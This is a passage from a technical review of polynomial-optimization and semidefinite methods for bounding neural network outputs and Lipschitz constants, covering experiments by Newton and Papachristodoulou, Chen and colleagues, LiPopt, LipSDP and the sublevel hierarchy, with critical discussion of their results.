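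Khalife and colleagues enclose the activation curve more tightly. They generate candidate quadratic inequalities from sample points, then check each one with a sum-of-squares certificate. For tanh, the check covers a strip around a polynomial approximation, wide enough to contain the true curve. Splitting the input interval into pieces allows a narrower strip. Each certificate is small because it involves only one neuron. They then use the inequalities in a first-order program like DeepSDP. The remaining error comes from the enclosure of the curve and the first-order relaxation of the network.

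### How the running time grows

Newton and Papachristodoulou drew the network parameters from a Gaussian distribution. They built the programs with the CS-TSSOS method in the Julia package TSSOS and solved them with MOSEK on a 4-core Intel Xeon machine with 16 GB of memory. They compared constant multipliers, which give a relaxation of order 1, with multipliers of degree 2, which give one of order 2. Term sparsity can make the order-2 bound looser than the bound from the full order-2 matrices.

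The preprint's experiments enlarged each network until a solve took more than 1,000 seconds. Both versions of the paper plot the solve times but don't list the values, so the results below are comparisons rather than exact times.

The first series of experiments uses networks with one input in [0.5, 1.5], one output, two neurons per layer and a growing number of layers. On ReLU networks, the split method with constant multipliers was much faster than DeepSDP, LayerSDP and the unsplit method. With degree-2 multipliers, it took about as long as DeepSDP and LayerSDP in the published version, and longer than DeepSDP in the preprint. The published version also includes α-β-CROWN, the winner of the 2022 verification competition, which propagates linear bounds through the network and subdivides the problem when they are too loose. On ReLU networks, α-β-CROWN's running time grew at a similar rate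 to the split method's, but α-β-CROWN broke down numerically beyond 400 layers. On sigmoid and tanh networks, the split method scaled much better than α-β-CROWN.

The second series, which appears only in the preprint, uses networks with eight neurons per layer. A clique of two neighbouring layers has 16 variables instead of four, and the number of order-2 moments per clique rises from 70 to 4,845. Degree-2 multipliers scaled poorly on ReLU networks, and on sigmoid and tanh networks they scaled worse than the unsplit method. Constant multipliers still did well. DeepSDP was competitive on shallow networks but not on deeper ones.

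In the third series, they fixed the depth at 100 layers and increased the width. The split method again scaled better than DeepSDP, LayerSDP and α-β-CROWN on ReLU networks. The unsplit method exceeded the time limit with more than two neurons per layer. With smooth activations, α-β-CROWN needed more than 1,000 seconds for a single neuron per layer.

### How close the bounds come

To assess accuracy, Newton and Papachristodoulou drew the polytopes for one network per activation function, each with two inputs and two outputs. The preprint's ReLU network has eight layers of eight neurons and inputs in [5, 15]. Constant multipliers gave the same polytope as DeepSDP. Degree-2 multipliers gave one that nearly matched the true output set.

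The published version repeats the test with five layers of eight neurons, with the same outcome, and adds solve times in seconds:

| Network | Degree-2 multipliers | Constant multipliers | DeepSDP | LayerSDP | α-β-CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 5 layers of 8 | 688 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 15.5 | 4.7 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 25 | too expensive | 71.0 | – | – | 38.9 | 0.05 |
| Tanh, 12 layers of 5 | 462 | 2.0 | – | – | 208 | 0.2 |

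DeepPoly, another method based on linear bounds, is very fast but known to be loose. On the ReLU network, order 2 of the hierarchy took about 200 times as long as order 1 and closed almost all of the visible gap. The comparison doesn't include an exact mixed-integer solver, which would have been a natural baseline for a network with only 40 hidden neurons.

With 25 neurons per layer, a clique has 50 variables, and the solver's dense matrix for it would take about 800 GB without term sparsity. The sigmoid experiment therefore used constant multipliers, and its result was still tighter than the bounds from α-β-CROWN and DeepPoly. On the tanh network, degree-2 multipliers gave the tightest bounds of any method tested. For both smooth activations, though, these are bounds over the sectors.

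In the ReLU comparison, the polytopes from DeepSDP and the split method agree, even though only DeepSDP includes the slope condition on pairs of neurons. This is surprising because, in the experiments of Fazlyab and colleagues, DeepSDP's bounds at five layers were about 18% lower than those of the SDP without that condition. Either the condition hardly matters for this network or DeepSDP ran without it.

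The other puzzle is the input box, which both versions write as linear inequalities. With constant multipliers, no constraint bounds u². A sum of squares without a u² term can't contain products of u with a neuron, so the ReLU equations of the first layer must have multiplier zero. The same argument then applies to each later layer in turn, so the ReLU equations have no effect and the bounds are looser than those of the triangle relaxation. To match DeepSDP, the code presumably used the quadratic form of the input limits.

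### What random, narrow networks can show

The size of the semidefinite program depends mainly on a network's shape, not its weights. Trained networks of the same shape should therefore have roughly the same running times, as long as the solver converges equally well and interval arithmetic removes about as many neurons. The second condition probably fails for the very deep networks.

Suppose a layer of two neurons follows another ReLU layer. Its inputs are never negative, so a neuron whose two weights and bias are all negative is off for every input. If the Gaussian distribution is centred at zero, this happens with probability 1/8 for one neuron and 1/64 for both. The chance that at least one layer switches off completely is then about 79% over 100 layers and above 99.8% over 400. Both figures are underestimates, because a layer can also switch off in other ways. Everything after such a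 layer is constant, and interval arithmetic finds its exact value. Unless Newton and Papachristodoulou discarded these networks, the deepest runs in the first series measure how quickly the software solves problems whose answers are already known.

This may be why those runs went so smoothly, while interior-point solvers failed on most of the deep trained networks of Ueda and colleagues.

With eight neurons per layer, whole layers rarely switch off, so the accuracy tests are more meaningful. The box [5, 15]² is still a mild choice because it lies well away from the origin and covers an angle of about 53 degrees as seen from there. If the biases are about as large as the weights, they matter little at such inputs, and a random first-layer neuron changes sign inside the box with a probability of roughly 30%. On average, only two or three of the eight neurons would then be unstable.

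The preprint's sigmoid network, with ten layers of 50 neurons, is also an easy case, but for a different reason. Its output "converges to a point", and the only other method tested was interval arithmetic. A tight bound on a nearly constant output is little evidence of how tight the bounds would be for a network whose output has to vary.

The experiments do not measure the gap in trained networks, whose weights are chosen so that the output reacts to the input. Image classifiers are also far wider than the networks tested. The accuracy tests do show that order 2 can remove nearly all of a large first-order gap in a network several layers deep, which the proofs for single layers could not show. In the preprint, Newton and Papachristodoulou list real networks as a next step.

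### A network with cubic activations

In April 2026 Balada Gaggioli and colleagues published a test on a network with a polynomial activation function, where the constraints are exact and the sector problem doesn't arise. The state sᵢ consists of three numbers, starts at zero and follows

sᵢ = F(Aᵢsᵢ₋₁ + bᵢxᵢ + cᵢ), with F(t) = t + αt³ applied to each entry.

Each stage also receives a new input xᵢ between −1 and 1, so the network resembles a controlled system more than an image classifier. The entries of Aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ are random, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.05. The goal is to find the largest and smallest values of the first state at each of up to 20 stages.

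Balada Gaggioli and colleagues used the chordal hierarchy, whose cliques have seven variables here. They again ran TSSOS with MOSEK, now on an 8-core laptop with 32 GB of RAM. The certified bounds form an envelope around the state's path. All 50 random trajectories stayed inside the envelope and came close to its edges, so the researchers conclude that the bounds are tight.

Random trajectories give an inner estimate of the range and the certificates an outer one, so the true range lies between them. How much this comparison proves depends on how well 50 samples explore the inputs. If one input dominates, they explore it well, because the largest of 50 random numbers between −1 and 1 is 0.96 on average. This is nearly the case here, because the matrices Aᵢ shrink a state to about a third of its length or less on average. Unless α is large, an input has therefore lost about 96% of its influence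 after three stages, and the twenty-stage problem is closer to a series of short problems than to one long one. The test confirms that the method runs at this length and gives correct envelopes, but a network that carries information through all its layers would be a harder test.

### Output ranges since 2023

Since the 2023 paper, nobody appears to have completed an order-2 run on the outputs of ReLU networks with wider layers. The July 2026 work of Azuma and colleagues studies order 2 and cites Newton and Papachristodoulou, but it consists of a theorem and one four-neuron example. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2024) applies the same kind of splitting to networks with two-valued activations and uses the fact that splitting loses nothing at order 1.

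In the most recent experiment, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, take a different approach to tight bounds, starting from the 0-SOS relaxation of Brown and colleagues. For two inputs and ten neurons, its matrix has 31 rows, while the unsplit order-2 moment matrix has 91. They solve the relaxation with a low-rank method whose factor has two columns, which leaves a small problem for a general nonlinear solver.

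If the solver stops at a point that is not optimal, its value is not a safe bound. Proving that a solution is optimal requires a set of multipliers, one per constraint, that makes a certain matrix positive semidefinite. In this relaxation, many sets of multipliers fit the same solution, and the set the solver returns may not make the matrix positive semidefinite even when the solution is optimal. Zhang and colleagues therefore search all the sets that fit the solution for one that does.

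They tested the method on 100 ReLU networks and compared it with an exact mixed-integer solver. The bounds were consistently tighter than those from the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues and matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. The certification step identified some solutions as only local optima. Running time grew about linearly with network size, while MOSEK's running time on the full matrix grew roughly cubically. The evidence dates from August 2026 and again comes from small networks, but it suggests that on such networks much of the gap left by the first-order relaxation can be closed without the fourth-degree moments used at order 2.

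## Experiments on Lipschitz constants

A number L is a Lipschitz constant of a function f on a region if |f(u) − f(u′)| ≤ L‖u − u′‖ for every two inputs u and u′ in the region. Multiplying L by the size of any perturbation within the region therefore bounds the resulting change in the output. One Lipschitz constant works for the whole region, whereas an output bound has to be recomputed for each new box of inputs.

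Two papers from 2020 used polynomial certificates to bound the Lipschitz constants of neural networks. Both measure an input change by its largest absolute entry, the ℓ∞ norm. This suits the robustness problem, where each pixel may change by at most ε.

### The steepest slope as a polynomial problem

If every input changes by at most a small δ, the output changes by at most δ times the sum of the absolute values of the partial derivatives. This sum is the dual norm of the gradient, and its largest value on a convex region is the smallest Lipschitz constant there. Absolute values are not polynomials, but |gᵢ| is the largest value of tᵢgᵢ over −1 ≤ tᵢ ≤ 1, so adding one variable tᵢ per input removes the absolute values.

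The gradient also depends on each neuron's slope s, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For one hidden layer with weights Wⱼᵢ and output weights cⱼ, the problem is to maximize

Σ tᵢWⱼᵢcⱼsⱼ over all inputs i and neurons j.

Chen and colleagues describe the slope exactly with two polynomial conditions,

s(s − 1) = 0 and (s − ½)v ≥ 0,

where v is the neuron's input. The first allows only 0 and 1, and the second rules out the wrong one unless v = 0. At the kink both values remain.

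This freedom at the kink can make the result too large. For example, if x₁ = x₂ = ReLU(u), the output x₁ − x₂ is always zero, but at u = 0 the conditions allow s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 0, so the result is 1 instead of 0. Chen and colleagues prove that the result is always a valid Lipschitz constant. For one hidden layer, it is also the smallest for almost all weights and biases, because neurons that reach their kinks at the same input then have linearly independent weights, so nearby inputs produce every combination of their slopes.

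The two-neuron network with output ReLU(u) − 2·ReLU(u − ½) has slope s₁ − 2s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the slopes of the two ReLUs. As u rises from −1 to 1, the network's slope is 0, then 1, then −1, so its Lipschitz constant is 1.

### LiPopt: linear programs without the inputs

*Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) simplifies the problem by leaving out the inputs. Its method, LiPopt, keeps the variables tᵢ and lets every slope range freely over [0, 1]. The paper's theorem assumes a differentiable activation function, which formally excludes ReLU, but the slopes of ReLU also lie in [0, 1].

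Letting each slope range over the interval [0, 1] doesn't loosen the bound, because the objective is linear in each slope separately and so reaches its maximum where every slope is 0 or 1. The bound becomes loose because LiPopt drops the link between slopes and inputs, including the biases that determine where each neuron switches, so each neuron can switch independently of the others. In the two-neuron network, LiPopt can choose s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1, which gives a slope of −2, although no input turns the second neuron on while the first is off. No certificate in this formulation can therefore prove a bound below 2, which is twice the true constant.

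LiPopt proves its bounds with Krivine–Stengle certificates, nonnegative combinations of products of the constraints, so each bound needs only a linear program. The toy network y = ReLU(u₁ + u₂) + ReLU(u₁ − u₂) shows how well this can work. Its Lipschitz constant is 2, and the objective is t₁(s₁ + s₂) + t₂(s₁ − s₂). Four products of two constraints suffice:

2 − t₁(s₁ + s₂) − t₂(s₁ − s₂) = s₁(1 − t₁) + s₂(1 − t₁) + (1 − s₁)(1 + t₂) + (1 − s₂)(1 − t₂).

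The objective has degree 2 for one hidden layer and degree 3 for two, and the certificate needs at least that degree. This is difficult because the number of products grows quickly with the degree. For 784 inputs and 100 neurons, Latorre and colleagues count about 1.5 million products at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3.

They reduce this number by splitting the variables into cliques. Each clique contains one neuron of the last hidden layer and everything upstream that connects to it. If each neuron connects to at most r neurons of the previous layer, the clique size depends on r and the depth, not on the width. With dense weights, every clique contains all the inputs. For 784 inputs and 500 neurons, degree 3 would still need about 1.9 billion products.

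Sparse weights are realistic for some networks. Latorre and colleagues trained a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and removed 95% of its weights without losing test accuracy. For one of its outputs they obtained these values:

| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Largest gradient norm at 50,000 random inputs | 84.2 |
| LiPopt, degree 4 | 88.3 |
| LiPopt, degree 3 | 94.6 |
| Shor relaxation with free slopes | 98.8 |
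| Product of the layers' own Lipschitz constants | 691.5 |

The sampled value is a lower bound on the true constant, so the degree-4 bound is at most 5% too high. The product of the layers' constants, which takes almost no computation, is about eight times too high.

Dense weights make the bounds looser and the programs larger. At degree 2, pseudo-moments with E[tᵢ] = 0, E[sⱼ] = ½ and E[tᵢsⱼ] = ±½ satisfy every constraint, and the signs can be chosen to match those of cⱼWⱼᵢ. The bound is therefore at least half the sum of all |cⱼWⱼᵢ|, as if no weights cancelled. A semidefinite constraint would limit how many of the E[tᵢsⱼ] can be large at once.

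### HR-2: one large first-order matrix and many small blocks

Chen and colleagues use semidefinite programs and keep the inputs. The usual split of order 2 would put each neuron's slope in a clique with all the inputs, which is far too large for images. They introduce each neuron's input vⱼ as a separate variable, so that the conditions on sⱼ involve only sⱼ and vⱼ. Only the linear equations vⱼ = Σ Wⱼᵢuᵢ + bⱼ then involve many variables.

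Their relaxation, HR-2, which adds only part of order 2, has these ingredients:

- One dense order-1 moment matrix covers all variables. It contains the products tᵢsⱼ in the objective.
- Each pair {uᵢ, tᵢ} and each pair {sⱼ, vⱼ} gets an order-2 moment matrix. With rows for 1, the two variables and their three products of degree 2, it is 6 × 6.
- The constraints on each pair get order-2 localizing matrices.
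- Each linear equation holds on average, and the average of its square is zero. In a positive semidefinite matrix, this makes the equation hold after multiplication by any single variable.

For 784 inputs and 500 neurons, the dense matrix has 2,569 rows and there are 1,284 small blocks.

The small blocks strengthen the link between slope and input. Order 1 requires only E[(s − ½)v] ≥ 0. The order-2 localizing matrix requires both E[sv] ≥ 0 and E[(1 − s)v] ≤ 0, so cases where a neuron is correctly on can no longer compensate for cases where it is wrongly off.

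In the two-neuron network, let u = ¼ with slopes (0, 1) have probability 0.9, and u = 3 with slopes (1, 1) have probability 0.1. With a suitable t, this distribution satisfies every order-1 constraint, so the order-1 bound is at least √3.7 ≈ 1.92, almost as loose as LiPopt's limit of 2. Order 2 excludes this distribution because E[(1 − s₁)u] is 0.225.

But the blocks do not constrain products between pairs. In the toy network, when the inputs u and v are all zero, every slope is allowed, and the Shor relaxation gives 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414 by the same geometry as for the network's output. Each pair's moments in this solution come from an actual probability distribution, in which vⱼ is always 0 and sⱼ = 1 with probability 0.854. Blocks on the same pairs therefore cannot exclude the solution at any order, and the bound stays at 2.414, although LiPopt proves the true value 2 at degree 2. Chen and colleagues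 sketch an argument that the limit of their hierarchy satisfies all the constraints, but the toy network shows that the bounds can stay above the true value, because only the first-order matrix constrains the products tᵢsⱼ.

The same construction works for every network with one hidden layer and no biases if the region contains the origin, so HR-2 is no better than the Shor relaxation with free slopes for these networks. The small blocks can help only if the biases matter on the region or the region excludes the origin.

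### Random networks with 80 inputs and 80 neurons

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on random networks, using a laptop with 8 GB of memory. They varied the number of connections per neuron up to 80, where every neuron is connected to every input. Their "global" bounds hold for inputs between −10 and 10. The table shows one network for each setting. The times are for the solver only and exclude setting up the program.

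| Connections per neuron | HR-2 | LiPopt, degree 3 | LiPopt, degree 4 | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.45 (3.1 s) | 1.55 (2.4 s) | 1.43 (128 s) | 1.05 |
| 40 | 2.05 (7.8 s) | 2.86 (10.4 s) | out of memory | 1.56 |
| 60 | 2.41 (8.6 s) | 3.85 (21.0 s) | out of memory | 1.65 |
| 80 | 2.68 (9.8 s) | 4.68 (71.5 s) | out of memory | 1.86 |

LiPopt at degree 4 gives a slightly tighter bound than HR-2 on the sparsest network but takes 40 times as long. With full weights, the HR-2 bound is at most 44% above the true constant, while the LiPopt bound at degree 3 could be 2.5 times too high.

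These results support semidefinite programming more than the use of order 2. On these networks, the Shor relaxation with exact slopes gave nearly the same global bounds as HR-2 in less time, though HR-2 was strictly better on a region of radius 0.1. I would expect this if the blocks work only through the biases, because small biases barely affect which neurons are on across a region as wide as [−10, 10] but almost entirely determine it on a tiny region.

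Chen and colleagues also used the bounds to certify a classifier with 80 inputs and 80 neurons, trained to separate points near a sphere of radius 1 from points near a sphere of radius 2. They computed one constant per method and applied it to a million random points in a box. For changes of up to 0.03 per input, the HR-2 constant certified 62% of the points and the LiPopt constant 5%. At 0.05, the shares were 37% and 0%. The margin that each point needs is proportional to the constant, so a moderately looser constant can make certification fail almost completely.

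### The trained digit classifier

The largest network tested has 784 inputs and 500 hidden neurons and classifies handwritten digits. Raghunathan and colleagues trained it in a 2018 paper, using a penalty derived from a first-order semidefinite bound. Chen and colleagues bounded the Lipschitz constant of one of its ten outputs. LiPopt at degree 3 ran out of memory.

| Method | Global bound | Solver time | Local bound, radius 0.1 | Solver time |
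|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shor relaxation | 17.85 | 2,869 s | 16.07 | 4,217 s |
| HR-2 | 14.56 | 12,246 s | 12.70 | 20,596 s |
| Sampled lower bound | 9.69 | – | 8.20 | – |

Here the order-2 blocks lower the bound by 18% globally and 21% locally, but the solver takes four to five times as long. The true global constant lies between 9.69, the lower bound from 50,000 random points, and 14.56, the HR-2 bound. Random points in 784 dimensions are unlikely to include the one where the network is steepest, so the HR-2 bound may be much less than 50% above the true constant.

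To certify images, one needs a constant for the difference between each pair of class scores. There are 45 pairs, and Chen and colleagues computed all 45 constants with HR-2 for inputs between −2 and 2, a region that contains every image and its perturbations. The constants range from 7.36 to 10.23. They are smaller than the bound for the single output, which is possible because anything two scores have in common cancels in their difference. An image is certified at radius ε if the predicted class leads every other class by more than ε times the constant for that pair. Among the 10,000 test images, this holds for these shares:

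| ε | Certified |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 98.8% |
| 0.02 | 97.2% |
| 0.03 | 95.2% |
| 0.04 | 92.8% |
| 0.05 | 90.2% |
| 0.06 | 87.1% |
| 0.07 | 83.0% |
| 0.08 | 78.3% |
| 0.09 | 73.5% |
| 0.10 | 67.6% |

At ε = 0.1, the earlier certificate of Raghunathan and colleagues reached 65%. Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the exact slopes, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. The 65% comes from a bound on the test error, which counts wrong predictions as failures. The criterion of Chen and colleagues uses the predicted class, so an image can count as certified even if the network misclassifies it.

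### Why deeper networks need more

With m hidden layers, each term of the gradient contains a product of m slopes, so the objective has degree m + 1. For two layers, the objective contains products tᵢsⱼsₖ′, where s′ denotes a slope in the second layer, but a first-order moment matrix has no entry for a product of three variables.

One remedy is to add a new variable for every product sⱼsₖ′. For two layers of 100 neurons, this gives 10,000 variables and a dense matrix that the solvers of 2020 could not handle. Chen and colleagues instead add a 3 × 3 matrix for every triple. Its rows are indexed by 1, tᵢ and sⱼsₖ′, so it contains the missing entry. These matrices are small, but a network with 784 inputs and two layers of 100 neurons would need 7.84 million of them. Grouping the triples gives fewer but larger matrices.

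Moment and Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies for Bounding the Outputs of ReLU Neural Networks tests the small matrices on random networks with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons. With full weights, the first-order version of the method, HR-1, gave an upper bound of 2.05 in 174 seconds. LiPopt gave 3.57 at degree 3 in 6 seconds and ran out of memory at degree 4. HR-1's bound is 3.3 times the sampled lower bound of 0.62, a much larger ratio than in any result with one hidden layer. On a sparser network, LiPopt could run at degree 4 and gave 0.85 after almost eight hours, against 1.16 for HR-1.

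### What a Lipschitz bound proves about robustness

As with output bounds, a certificate proves that the prediction cannot change, but an image without one may be just as safe.

The method gives loose certificates because it combines the margin at one image with the steepest slope anywhere in the region. Most points in the box from −2 to 2 look nothing like a digit, yet a steep slope at those points weakens the certificate of every image. Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly does not remove this problem. For example, the two-neuron network has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 and reaches its maximum of ½ at u = ½, so the Lipschitz bound for changes of up to 0.1 is 0.6. A direct bound on the output over the same interval could prove ½.

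Local constants, computed separately for each image, would give tighter bounds. But at the speed of the local HR-2 run, computing nine constants for each of 10,000 images would take about 59 years of solver time. Nine semidefinite programs per image could instead bound the nine score differences directly. The exact maximum of a score difference over the box is never larger than its value at the image plus ε times the exact local constant. So a Lipschitz bound is worth computing when one constant can be reused for many inputs, as the 45 constants were here, or when a proof needs the constant itself, for example to show that a feedback loop containing a neural network is stable.

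### Semidefinite Lipschitz bounds since 2020

The method that later work builds on is older than HR-2 and uses no higher-order moments. Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues published LipSDP in 2019. It applies DeepSDP's slope condition to one neuron at two different network inputs. If Δv and Δx are the differences in the neuron's input and output, the condition is

Δx(Δx − Δv) ≤ 0.

LipSDP multiplies this inequality by a nonnegative weight for each neuron and searches for weights that prove ‖Δy‖² ≤ L²‖Δu‖², where Δu and Δy are the differences in the network's input and output. This certificate has degree 2 and uses the ℓ2 norm, so the bound must be multiplied by the square root of the number of inputs to hold for the ℓ∞ norm, which is a factor of 28 for 784 pixels. In the tests of Latorre and colleagues on networks with one hidden layer, the converted LipSDP bounds were too large to plot, so the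 ℓ2 methods have not replaced LiPopt and HR-2 for ℓ∞ bounds, the problem those two were designed for.

For the ℓ2 norm, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP as the least conservative polynomial-time method, but says it scales very poorly to deep and wide networks. Research since LipSDP has mostly focused on speed. *ECLipsE* (2024) splits LipSDP's single large matrix condition into one small problem per layer, linked by a matrix that summarizes all earlier layers, so computation grows linearly with depth. A faster variant replaces each small problem with a formula. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), which uses such bounds to prove stability, reports that the ECLipsE bounds are nearly as tight as LipSDP's. The same paper describes EP-LipSDP, which turns LipSDP into an eigenvalue problem with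 the same optimum.

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares Lipschitz bounds for a three-layer digit classifier of width 100. The product of the layers' norms gave a bound of 26.78, and ECLipsE, which uses semidefinite programming, gave 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged but can change the product of norms. Searching for the best such rescaling lowered the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds, more than half of ECLipsE's improvement in about a tenth of the time.

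Kuang and colleagues also point out that all these global methods ignore the biases, so their bounds have to hold for the worst possible biases. For the two-neuron network this rules out any bound below 2, since moving the ½ from the second neuron to the first produces a network with slope −2. Kuang and colleagues prove that the overestimate can grow in proportion to the width of a layer. HR-2 has an advantage over LipSDP's faster successors on the whole input space, because its conditions on slopes and inputs use the biases.

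On a smaller region, a Lipschitz bound can use the biases again without any order-2 matrix. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) computes a range for every neuron's input, layer by layer. Each range is centred on the neuron's input at the middle of the region, and its half-width is the region's radius times a Lipschitz bound for that neuron. If the range excludes zero, the neuron's slope is fixed at 0 or 1, which tightens the ranges in the following layers. As the region shrinks, the bounds approach the norm of the gradient at the region's centre, which is the smallest value possible. The computation still grows linearly with depth.

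This treatment handles each neuron's slope separately and allows every combination of slopes among the unstable neurons, as LiPopt does. HR-2 can exclude some of these combinations, but nobody appears to have compared it, or any other relaxation with order-2 terms, with the new local bounds.

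## Experiments that add only part of the second order

HR-2 kept one order-1 matrix for all variables and added order-2 matrices for pairs. *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) generalized this idea to allow many steps between order 1 and order 2. Other researchers add single products of variables instead of small matrices. Both approaches avoid the order-2 matrix of a whole clique, which does not fit in memory for layers of ordinary width.

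### Level and depth

The construction starts from the order-1 relaxation. For each constraint, the user picks q subsets of l variables, and each subset gets an order-2 moment matrix and an order-2 localizing matrix for that constraint. Chen and colleagues call l the level and q the depth. A certificate can then use squares of quadratic polynomials, and can multiply constraints by squares of linear polynomials, as long as each square uses only the variables of one subset. Level 0 is the Shor relaxation. A level equal to the number of variables in a clique gives full order 2 on that clique. HR-2 is the special case with level 2 for the constraints on pairs and level 0 for the rest.

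The same construction works between any order d and the next. With n variables, the largest matrix has

max{C(n + d, d), C(l + d + 1, d + 1)}

rows. For 100 variables and d = 1, the order-1 matrix has 101 rows and each subset of eight variables adds a matrix with 45 rows. The full order-2 matrix would have 5,151.

The effect of both numbers is easiest to see on Max-Cut, which has a variable equal to 1 or −1 for each node of the graph. Chen (2022), in *Robustness Verification of ReLU Networks using Polynomial Optimization*, reports a Shor upper bound of 629 for a graph with 800 nodes whose best cut has the value 564.

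| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 1 | 629 | 608 | 581 | 564 |
| Depth 2 | 629 | 596 | 566 | 564 |
| Depth 3 | 629 | 582 | 564 | – |

Level 5 with depth 1 reached 564 in 10 seconds, while the term-sparsity method took 125 seconds. Pairs never help, because the Shor relaxation represents each node by a unit vector, and two random signs can have any correlation that two unit vectors can have. Triples do help, because three unit vectors at angles of 120 degrees have pairwise products that sum to −3/2. The pairwise products of three signs sum to at least −1, since two of the signs are always equal.

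### Choosing the subsets

A clique of 50 variables has more than 500 million subsets of size eight, and Chen and colleagues know of no algorithm that finds the best ones. They compared several rules:

- Draw the subsets at random.
- Take runs of consecutive variables, in order.
- Solve the order-1 relaxation first, then take the runs whose part of the moment matrix has the largest norm.
- For Max-Cut, take the runs with the largest edge weights.
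- Prefer subsets that lie in many cliques, or in few.

They also tried two combinations of these rules. The eight comparisons covered two Max-Cut graphs at levels 4 and 6 and depths 1 and 2. Random choice gave the tightest bound in four of them, once in a tie. Consecutive runs and edge weights each gave the tightest bound in two, and the rule that uses the order-1 solution never did.

The differences were small. On one graph at level 6 and depth 1, the bounds ranged from 705.7 to 717.2, with 709.5 for random choice. The Shor bound was 740.9 and the best cut was 651. The results on two graphs are limited evidence, but they don't favor an elaborate rule, and Chen and colleagues used consecutive runs in all their later tests.

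### Output bounds for random networks

The network tests use one hidden layer with random weights and as many neurons as inputs, from 5 to 50. They bound a linear function of the neurons over a box of half-width ε. Each neuron forms a clique with all the inputs, and its subset contains the neuron and the first l − 1 inputs. The depth is always 1, so the tests measure only the effect of the level. The table gives results for ε = 10, with solver times in the last two columns. The reference value is the exact maximum or the best known lower bound on it.

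| Neurons | Reference | Shor | Level 4 | Level 6 | Level 8 | Gap removed | Shor time | Level 8 time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.63 | 3.51 | 3.00 | 2.74 | 2.74 | 87.5% | 0.01 s | 1.8 s |
| 10 | 3.49 | 4.88 | 4.69 | 4.60 | 4.48 | 28.8% | 0.06 s | 30 s |
| 20 | 9.24 | 16.48 | 16.03 | 15.75 | 15.48 | 13.8% | 0.6 s | 67 s |
| 30 | 17.22 | 38.06 | 37.72 | 36.82 | 35.89 | 10.4% | 5.1 s | 103 s |
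| 50 | 27.34 | 73.59 | 72.10 | 71.19 | 69.92 | 7.9% | 82 s | 333 s |

In the smallest network a clique has only six variables, so levels 6 and 8 are both full order 2 on every clique. The bound is still 2.74. If 2.63 is the exact maximum, the gap may come from the splitting, which drops all products between neurons.

With ten neurons, a subset of eight variables no longer contains all the inputs, and the gain drops sharply. This is probably because each neuron's ReLU equation contains every input. If the subset holds only seven of them, multiplying the equation by a quadratic polynomial in the subset's variables creates products with the other inputs, such as x·u₉·u₁². These products have to cancel in the certificate, but hardly any other terms contain them, so most of the new multipliers are useless. HR-2 avoids this problem by treating each neuron's input v as a separate variable.

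At 50 neurons, level 8 takes four times as long as the Shor relaxation and lowers the bound by 5%. Splitting the matrix into overlapping cliques probably adds time too. On a dense Max-Cut graph with 100 nodes, computing the order-1 bound took 139 seconds with 13 overlapping cliques and 10 seconds with a single matrix, and the bound was the same. The cliques in the network tests overlap in all but one variable.

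With ε = 0.1, level 8 removed 25% of the gap for one of the ten networks and less than 8% for six, and made no visible difference for the other three. These tests can't show whether higher levels certify more networks. Nine of the ten have a positive reference value, so no valid bound can be negative, and the Shor bound was already negative for the tenth.

### Lipschitz constants at higher levels

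The gains are larger for Lipschitz constants, at least on the wide box. The table compares bounds for the whole region (ε = 10) and for a small one (ε = 0.1), again with depth 1.

| Neurons | Reference, ε = 10 | Shor | Level 8 | Reference, ε = 0.1 | Shor | Level 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.581 | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| 20 | 2.68 | 2.88 | 2.75 | 1.73 | 2.23 | 2.19 |
| 30 | 5.60 | 6.16 | 6.06 | 4.10 | 5.09 | 5.04 |
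| 40 | 7.40 | 9.07 | 8.78 | 5.02 | 7.30 | 7.07 |

On the wide box, level 8 removes the entire gap for 10 neurons, 65% of it for 20 and 17% for 40. Solver time at 40 neurons rises from 33 to 334 seconds. On the small box, level 8 removes between 5% and 17% of the gap for these four networks.

The subsets here probably help so little because they contain only a few of the raw inputs, which do not determine whether a neuron is on. HR-2, whose blocks contain the neuron's whole input, helped more on small regions.

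The one comparison with the complete second order uses a random network with 20 inputs and two neurons. Chen and colleagues enclosed its outputs in an ellipsoid and maximized a logarithm that grows as the ellipsoid shrinks. Order 1 gave 0.48 in 0.06 seconds, and full order 2 gave 0.62 in 216 seconds. Adding only part of order 2 gave 0.60 in 6 seconds at level 1 and 0.61 in 8 seconds at level 2. So a small part of order 2 can bring most of its benefit, but the evidence in networks comes from one example with two neurons. Chen and colleagues call adapting the method to large real networks a big challenge.

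### Binary networks: a few products at order 1

*Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* uses the order-1 relaxation and adds a few well-chosen products. In binary neural networks, every weight is −1, 0 or 1, and every hidden neuron outputs the sign of its input. A hidden neuron with input v and output x therefore satisfies x² = 1 and xv ≥ 0. The network's inputs can be any real numbers in the allowed region.

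Suppose the neuron has m nonzero weights and bias b, and let s be the weighted sum without the bias, so that v = s + b. The previous layer's values lie between −1 and 1, so s lies between −m and m. The linear relaxation uses two inequalities:

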